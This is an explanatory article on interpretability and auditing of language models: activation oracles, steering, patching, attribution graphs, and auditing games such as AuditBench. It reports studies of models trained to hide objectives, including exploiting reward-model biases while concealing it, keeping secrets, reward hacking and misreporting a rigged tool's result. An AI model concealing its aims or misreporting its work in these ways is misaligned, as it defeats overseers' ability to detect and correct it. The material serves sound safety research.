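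*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles on three tasks where nearby text doesn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, but it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the activation.

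Text inversion doesn't explain every success. Millicent Li and colleagues designed a test called PersonaQA, in which a model learns facts about fictional people through extra training, and the investigator then records its activations while it reads only a person's name. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, oracles for the open models named the right attribute, such as a favourite food or sport, about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. None of these facts appeared in the text, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations. The low scores may partly reflect the models' own knowledge, which was unreliable when the researchers rephrased the questions.

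### The second model's own guesses

Because the second model is a capable language model, it may add its own conclusions. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. A second model with practice at guessing nationalities might infer this from those facts. Its answer would be correct about the user but wrong about the target model. A linear probe can make a similar mistake, but it has far less capacity to reason.

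The second model may sometimes be able to answer without the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examines Chinese models that avoid certain political topics. The second model, called the oracle, was built from a model that had learned about the same topics in training, and this knowledge dominated its answers. Researchers can check for this problem by asking the oracle the same question without an activation. If the answer is just as good, the activation contributed nothing.

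An oracle can also invent an explanation based on the question it is asked. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned an NLA's verbaliser into an oracle and asked it about a response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. They find such inventions harder to interpret than an NLA's, because an NLA is not given a question that could shape what it invents.

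### Question wording and vague answers

Small changes in a question's wording can change an oracle's results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rephrasing a question moved scores by as much as 10% in either direction. Some of this variation comes from a bias towards one answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen oracles often answer "No" regardless of the question.

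The underlying scores may still contain useful information. Suppose an oracle has to detect flattery in four replies, and we subtract its score for "No" from its score for "Yes". The two flattering replies get −1 and −2, and the two honest ones get −3 and −4. The oracle answers "No" every time, so its accuracy is 50%, but both flattering replies rank above both honest ones. On a real flattery detection task, Bauer and colleagues found an accuracy of 0.50 and a ranking score of 0.83, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. They argue that this bias explains much of the oracles' apparent failure at detecting flattery.

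When a question names two options, their order can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, repeats the question with the two words reversed, and averages the results.

Vague answers are harder to correct for. "The model is working through a problem and considering its next step" is true of almost any reasoning, so it gives the investigator almost no information. Bauer and colleagues attribute much of this vagueness to the LatentQA data. Its questions often ask for details of a complicated prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations, which trains the oracle to guess or give general answers.

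### Checking a description

A simple way to check an NLA's claim is to see whether it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that appeared more than once were more likely to be true. However, a describer can also repeat a mistake, as the oracle did with the numbers it gave most often, so it helps to check that the claim doesn't appear just as often for unrelated texts.

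Filtering for recurring claims can also discard correct information that appears in only one place. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on models with a secret word, the NLA mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else.

An investigator can ask an oracle the same question several times and accept only answers that mostly agree. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 100 items, this method would give about 18 right answers and one wrong one, which is about 28 fewer right answers than single attempts would give.

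A deletion test checks a claim by removing it from the description and measuring how much the reconstructor's error rises. Suppose the full description gives a squared error of 0.20. Without the phrase "Korean court history" the error rises to 0.35, and without "King Jungjong" only to 0.22. The first phrase contributes more to the reconstruction, so it is more likely to reflect the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. But the results were noisy for individual passages, and false claims related to the text also improved the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims. They consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

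Developers can also train the verbaliser to make fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could disprove. Accuracy improved substantially, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. When they used a similar penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised one mentioned only a "likely university setting". The judge also ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, which often matter most to an auditor.

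Those claims need evidence from another method. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's description suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. When the researchers traced which internal features contributed to the answer, they found that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, which supports the description. Researchers can also edit a description, use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations, and test whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

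### Later oracles and AObench

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix the vagueness, hallucination and text inversion. Their largest improvement came from new training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two. It then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from the first part's activations. They also trained the oracle on text that the target model had written, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which they inserted the activations.

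AObench measures progress with 11 tests. One gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ, so an oracle that only recovers the tokens would fail. Others ask the oracle to identify the subject of a problem, predict a number, recognise that a question lacks some information, or say whether the model is about to revise its reasoning. Some tests score whether an answer is specific and whether it contains invented details.

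On a scale where guessing scores 0, the changes raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Doubling the insertion strength made little difference overall but improved the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal. They also trained a version that received the earlier text instead of the activations. It performed about as well, though they don't consider that single run strong evidence. If the result holds, an oracle would still help reveal what a particular activation contains, but monitoring a model with one would have no advantage over reading the text.

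More activations also help. When the oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its reasoning, its average score was 1.26 out of 5 with one token's activation and 2.10 with 50. With about 20 tokens, it matched a model that could read the full text, and with 50 it did better than that model. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA did better on most tests when it received activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, but it was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

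The best training data for an oracle depends on the question it will be asked. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles, one trained on a mix of data from Choi and colleagues' 2026 work and one on the study's own data. The oracle trained on the mix had the higher average ranking score across five tests (0.849 against 0.817). The one trained on the study's own data was much better at detecting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored (0.950 against 0.808), but worse on the other four tests. An investigator should test an oracle on cases with known answers that resemble the question they want to ask.

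## Changing the hidden state to check a reading

A probe, a lens or a written description can be right about what an activation contains without showing that the network uses that information. To test whether it does, a researcher changes the activation while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as the reading predicts. If a description mentions that a model plans to rhyme with "rabbit", replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the activation should change the rhyme.

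### Removing, adding and replacing

To remove a direction d from an activation h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · d / d · d) d

The earlier complaint probe had the direction d = (1, 0, 1, 0). For h = (2, 0, 1, −1), h · d is 3 and d · d is 2. Subtracting 3/2 = 1.5 times d from h leaves (0.5, 0, −0.5, −1), and the reading along d falls from 3 to 0. The table shows what this does to the three-token model from the logit lens example.

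| Token | Output vector | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| dog | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| car | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | −1.5 |

The top token changes from "cat" to "dog", although the score for "dog" stays the same. Researchers call this kind of removal ablation. They often repeat it at several layers, because a later layer may write the same information into the residual stream again.

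In steering, the researcher adds a direction d to the hidden state h, replacing it with h + αd, where α sets the strength. For example, adding 3 × (0, 0, 1, 0) to the original h gives (2, 0, 4, −1), which raises the logit for "car" from 0 to 3, making it the highest.

Patching uses an activation from another input instead of a chosen direction:

1. Pick two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as questions about the capital of the state containing Dallas and the capital of the state containing Oakland.
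2. Run the Oakland question and save the activation at one layer and token.
3. Run the Dallas question, but put the saved activation in the same place and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento.

If it does, the activation at that place can carry the information that separates the two answers. But patching the whole activation transfers everything that differs between the inputs, including the city and the state. The experiment described at the start was narrower because it swapped only the features for Texas and California.

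Removal tests whether an output depends on some information, and steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce that output. The results can differ. If a network outputs "yes" when either of two units is active, activating one unit is enough to produce "yes", but switching one off changes nothing while the other is still active.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Almost any large enough change to an activation will affect the output. The removal above changed h by a vector of length 2.12. Adding 2.12 to the second unit instead gives (2, 2.12, 1, −1), which raises the logit for "dog" to 3.12 and, like the removal, makes "dog" the top token. So the switch from "cat" to "dog" is weak evidence that d in particular matters.

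Researchers therefore repeat an intervention with random directions of the same length. In a layer with thousands of units, a random direction barely overlaps with any particular direction that later layers respond to, so this control is fairly easy to beat. Directions for other real concepts are a harder control to beat.

Trying a range of strengths also helps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suppressed features for antonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated features for synonyms. The model then gave a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, in English, French and Chinese. But this happened only when the synonym features were set to about four times their activation in an ordinary prompt, and the researchers used six times. The experiment shows that these features can change which operation the model performs, but not that they do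 so alone at normal strength.

Strong steering can also make the output incoherent. A model that produces gibberish will stop writing "rabbit" whether or not it had planned to write that word. Researchers should count how many outputs still make sense and check whether the predicted alternative appears, not just whether the original answer disappears.

Another useful control is to intervene at a different place. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the second line ended in "habit", and when they injected "green", it ended in "green". Steering had an effect only at the line break, as one would expect if the planning happened there.

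Anthropic says the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, so they are less likely to have just found what they expected. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the tool may have missed some plans.

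Researchers can also bias a test by adjusting it after seeing the results. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them. But *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the tools behind the study, reports that they typically tried several layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. This helps to find an effect, but overstates how large it would be at a layer chosen in advance.

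### Editing a description to steer a model

An NLA makes it possible to write an intervention in ordinary words, because its reconstructor turns descriptions back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same line about the carrot. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, so they tested whether the model was planning that rhyme:

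1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Use the reconstructor to turn both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. Subtract the first activation from the second to get the difference, Δ.
4. Scale Δ to a chosen fraction α of the length of the model's own activation h, and add it to h at the line break.

The new activation is

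h′ = h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|

Suppose h is (2, 0, 1, −1) as before. The reconstructor turns the original description into (2, 0, 1, 0) and the edited one into (0, 2, 1, 0). It gets the fourth unit wrong both times, but the error cancels in the difference, which is (−2, 2, 0, 0). With α = 0.5, Δ shrinks to a length of 1.22, and h′ is (1.13, 0.87, 1, −1). The logit for "cat" falls to 1.13 and the logit for "dog" rises to 1.87, so "dog" becomes the top token.

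On Opus 4.6, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" once α reached 0.5, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. One line ended in "a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried direct patching, which replaces h with the reconstruction of the edited description, scaled to the length of h. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. Patching brings in the reconstructor's errors, which subtraction can cancel. In the example, patching would erase the −1 in the fourth unit. Steering can also make the edit stronger than it would naturally be.

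The researchers suggest three reasons why even steering worked only partly: the plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be inaccurate. Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the first explanation. When they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located that model's planning, direct patching consistently produced "mouse".

The rabbit test has another weakness. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the edit might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem.

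The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five of these descriptions and used the average difference to steer the model at the last character of the formula.

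The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the steering hadn't just disrupted the model. The edit didn't change any mention of odd or even numbers, which makes this better evidence that the model used information about the reward to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

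### Tracing how a model reached one answer

Interventions are most useful when there is a specific claim to test. For a question like the one about Dallas, a researcher may not know which steps to look for. An attribution graph proposes some. It is a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and how they affected each other. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLPs, using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.
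2. Run the original model on one prompt and record which earlier tokens its attention parts draw on. The graph treats these attention patterns as fixed.
3. Add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, so that the final outputs match exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least.
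6. Label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group those with similar roles.
7. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model to test the proposed steps.

A feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a feature for "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature for "Texas", it contributes 3. If the only other contribution is −1, the total input to "Texas" is 2. The contributions can be added because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed and the features replace the MLPs' more complicated calculations.

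For the Dallas question, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. Both results fit the proposed steps. The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

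Even a small contribution can decide an answer. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model trained to exploit its scorers' biases answered "Chocolate". In the graph, most of the support for this answer came from a general tendency to mention chocolate in recipes, and the features for those biases contributed only weakly. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". This can happen when two answers have close scores. If they score 5.0 and 4.9, removing a contribution of 0.2 from the first puts the second ahead.

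Researchers can also use a graph to check a written description. In the earlier case of the rigged calculator, the graph showed that the final answer drew on both the 491 the model had worked out before using the tool and the 492 the tool returned, but features for a number ending in 91 contributed more than a feature for a number ending in 92.

The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy then, rather than planning to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but the graph is still an estimate. A more direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and check whether the model then reports 492.

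### How often the graphs help, and what they miss

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. An experienced reader can sometimes spot the main steps in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. If the unsuccessful graphs take just as long, finding an informative one takes four to eight hours on average, not including the experiments to confirm it.

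Some of the failures come from treating attention as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following that letter, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on where the model directed its attention, which the graph takes as given.

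In other cases, too much of the calculation ends up in the error terms. When a user asked for harmful software in deliberately scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. A graph also includes only active features by default, so it can miss features that matter because something has switched them off.

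The replacement may also reach the same output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this in the small 18-layer model they used to develop the method. They removed features from the original model and compared the effects on other features with the strengths of influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. In a broader test, changes had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers, so long chains of steps are less reliable than short ones.

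Tests of a graph can also be circular. In one common test, researchers hold part of the model at chosen values, which guarantees that some intermediate features will change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

The addition problem from the start shows why even those results need careful interpretation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is consistent with adding 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest. The features clearly affect the last digit, but the match between 98 and 9 + 9 may be a coincidence.

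Outside researchers can now run such tests themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that makes attribution graphs for popular open models. Users can also set features to any value and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia hosts an online interface for the library and has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

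### When an intervention creates its own effect

An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. For example, a unit might normally stay between 4 and 6, while a later unit becomes active only when the first exceeds 8. Raising the first unit to 10 activates the later one and may change the output, even though the later unit is never active in normal use. Removing the first unit's effect by setting it to 0 can cause the same problem, because 0 is also outside its normal range. Researchers often use a unit's average value over ordinary inputs instead of 0, but the resulting combination of values may still be unusual.

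Patching only one direction can create an unusual state even when both original activations are normal. Suppose French text produces the activation (1, 0, 0, 0) and English text produces (−1, 0, 0, 0). Later layers ignore the first unit and would produce French words if the second unit were positive, but that unit is always 0 in normal use.

A researcher who searches for the direction with the most convincing effect might find (1, 1, 0, 0). Along it, French has a reading of 1 and English a reading of −1, so it distinguishes the two perfectly. To give the English activation the French reading, the researcher adds (1, 1, 0, 0), which results in (0, 1, 0, 0). The second unit is now active, and the model writes French. The direction passes both tests, although the network doesn't normally use either unit to choose the language.

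In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) call this problem an interpretability illusion. One check is to patch the whole activation. In the example, this gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and the output doesn't change because the second unit stays at 0. Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute the interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argue that the definition of an illusion also covers some reasonable explanations, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions.

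### When the network compensates

Other parts of a network can take over the function of a removed part, which hides the effect of removing it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model completes this with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy it. The paper calls these backup heads.

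Suppose the main heads add 3 to the score for "Mary" and the backup heads add nothing. If the backup heads add 2.5 once the main ones are disabled, the score falls by only 0.5, which greatly understates what the main heads originally contributed. Holding the backup heads at their original values while disabling the main ones lowers the score by the full 3. This larger drop measures how much the main heads contributed to the original answer, while the smaller one measures how well the network can manage without them.

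In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report similar compensation between whole layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, the random switching off of units during training that might otherwise have explained why networks learn backups. A removal that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the removed part was unimportant.

### Finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

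Interventions can also locate the activations that help a model recall a fact. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the subject's name, such as "the Space Needle", until the model no longer gives the right city. They then restore the original activation at one layer and token at a time and measure how much of the probability for "Seattle" returns. A large effect at one layer might suggest that the model stores the fact there and that this is the best layer to edit.

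Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They edited MLP weights at different layers to replace one fact with another, and compared their success with the results of causal tracing. The tracing results were essentially no help in choosing which layer to edit. In one of several variations of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the layer they edited was still a far better predictor.

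Tracing shows where restoring an activation helps recover an answer, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. If a fact passes through layers 5 to 10, an edit at layer 10 may replace it even if restoring layer 5 had the largest effect. Makelov and colleagues suggest that dormant pathways like the one in the French example may also explain why edits succeed at layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. An edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Rome therefore isn't evidence that the edited layer originally stored the landmark's location.

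### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting a model is often a better way to control what it writes than changing its hidden state. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *AxBench*, a benchmark that uses the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent.

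The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into every sentence and neglecting the answer.

Prompting steered the model better than all existing methods that change activations, and fine-tuning, which gives the model extra training, came second. Steering with SAE features wasn't competitive. On a separate test of detecting concepts, methods that read activations did best, including taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept. So a direction can be good for detecting a concept without being good for controlling it.

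These results cover two fairly small models and particular ways of choosing directions and strengths. Prompting also can't replace steering as a test of whether one direction affected the original answer, because a prompt that asks for a different answer changes the input and activations throughout the network.

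## Comparing inspection with prompting on hidden knowledge

Prompting also competes with inspection at finding out what a model is hiding. To compare the two, researchers need models whose secrets they already know, so they plant the secrets themselves. The test is known as an auditing game and has five steps:

1. Train a model to have a certain fact, habit or aim, and not to admit it.
2. Check that the model acts on what it has learned.
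3. Give investigators who don't know the secret some tools, such as a chat window, an SAE or a way to search the training data.
4. Compare their conclusions with the planted secret.
5. Repeat with different tools.

Comparing success rates with and without a tool shows how much the tool adds, if there are enough attempts. Suppose investigators succeed in 30 of 100 attempts with chat alone and in 45 of 100 with chat and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE seems to add 15 percentage points, but given chance variation alone, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

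### One aim behind dozens of habits

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Its target is the model mentioned earlier that exploits the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers trained a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first learned from documents about a made-up research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

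An investigator can find some of the model's habits just by chatting with it. Someone who asks for enough recipes will notice that it keeps adding chocolate. It is harder to discover that one aim explains the chocolate, the requests for tips and the broken coding conventions.

Four teams of researchers played the game without knowing the hidden aim, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to the training data. Each team can play only once, because afterwards its members know the answer.

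### Agents in place of teams

Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same state as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on the game, letting it chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the rate could rise this much without any single agent improving. The researchers also used this game to develop the agent, which may have raised both figures.

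Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper.

The SAE may therefore have been working as a complicated search engine. An SAE that has processed many documents about reward-model biases can learn a feature for them, and the text that activates this feature most will probably come from those documents. Training this SAE requires having the documents, and an investigator who has them could search them directly. An SAE may also miss an idea that the model pieced together from many documents if none of them states it outright.

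### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether an NLA could reveal the aim without this help. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that didn't include the planted documents. As the investigator, they used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model didn't know about the original game. An agent won if its report established that the model under investigation knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, but not if it only listed odd habits.

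| Training data that the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| All stages of training | Success rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, which included the planted documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary of the study. In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions called the chocolate an example of a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting the model's habits.

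In this game, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. Inspection with the NLA mainly helped them explain habits that prompting had already revealed.

Text search was the better tool when agents could search only the first stage of the training data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search every stage did worse, even though their data included the same documents. They seemed to assume that the problem had started in the later stages, so they mostly searched there.

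The result without training data is the best evidence here that inspection can find something prompting misses, but an agent with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had an advantage because earlier work on this game had found a feature for reward-model biases just before the middle of the model, and they trained the NLA on a layer there. Text from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

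The grading may also have helped the NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers thought the earlier grading instructions gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule. They tuned the new instructions on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then used the same instructions for all the tools. The change seems reasonable, but it matters most for tools that provide evidence from a model's internals.

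It is also unclear how much the NLA read from the activations. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the planted documents. It sometimes named the Oxford study, which could have come from those weights. The weights alone don't easily explain why references to reward models varied by layer and were most common at the token that opens the model's turn. Information from either source would help an auditor find out what the target had learned, but only information from the activations could show that the target was representing this knowledge when it added the chocolate.

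Some of the information is available without reading hidden layers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that models give to output tokens. For a model from the same game, the top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in one of the biases) and "AI". The match with the biases is striking, but the researchers already knew the biases when they picked out these tokens. An investigator who didn't know them might not form a theory about reward models from the token "AI".

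### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models for three tasks with simpler secrets, which makes it easier to see when each method works.

| Task | What the model learned to do | What the investigator had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word without saying it | The word, in one guess |
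| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User Gender | Answer as if the user were female (or male) while denying any knowledge of this | Female or male, in one guess |

In Taboo, the secret word never appears in the training data. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which used the same game, explains that the user in the training conversations never guesses the word. The model therefore has to infer the word from the hints it learns to give.

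The investigator was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It received one prompt and reply, sometimes with evidence from the activations of the model under study. When the prompts were ordinary requests, evidence from a lens or an SAE improved its guesses in most settings. The same kind of evidence from the original model, before it had learned the secret, generally didn't help, so the improvement came from the secret and not from how the evidence was presented. Tokens from the lens were more useful than descriptions of SAE features, probably because a secret word or gender is easy to express as a token.

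The results changed when the prompts asked for the secret directly. Prompting methods that control part of the text the model continues revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Inspection also helped on these two tasks, but less, and no method worked well for the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to reveal its secret without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may not contain it. It therefore makes more sense to record activations while the model is doing something that depends on the secret, such as giving a hint, than while it is refusing to answer.

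According to Anthropic's summary, activation oracles later matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests, including one that involved working out that extra training had made a model misaligned. Prompting worked better on the remaining test, the encoded instruction. Although the researchers had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, the oracles could interpret models with secrets they had never encountered. They were also easy to use. For Taboo, the investigator took activations from the start of the model's turn and asked the oracle for the secret word.

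A secret word is a good target for an oracle because every hint the model gives depends on that word. HARP's search, described earlier, did nearly as well without any training. Oracles do much worse on less definite questions. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a model sometimes changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell these cases from ones where the model hadn't tried to please the user.

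### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one or a few secrets may not apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, which covers 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The researchers combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gives four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

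An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had a chat window and usually one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all forms of prompting in which a second language model systematically wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Their success rates were 51.6% to 58.0%. Without the second model, the same forms of prompting scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat.

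The effect of inspection depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The table gives the average change for five tools: a lens, an SAE, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change from adding an inspection tool |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By imitating replies that reveal nothing | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
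| From conversations demonstrating it | By imitating replies that reveal nothing | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | Also by learning to avoid its earlier confessions | 3.5 points lower |
| From conversations demonstrating it | Also by learning to avoid its earlier confessions | 3.8 points lower |

Inspection helped most on the targets that were already easiest to audit. The researchers had also developed their tools on 12 of the models, all from the first two rows, which might explain part of the drop in the last two. Of the five, the oracle and one kind of steering did best, while the lens and the SAE helped little on any type of model.

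Results varied widely between some behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. In the easier-to-audit version that learned this from documents, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE, 14 with the oracle and 15 with the best prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No inspection tool helped with this one, but one prompting tool had the model generate user messages, and in many of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

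### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

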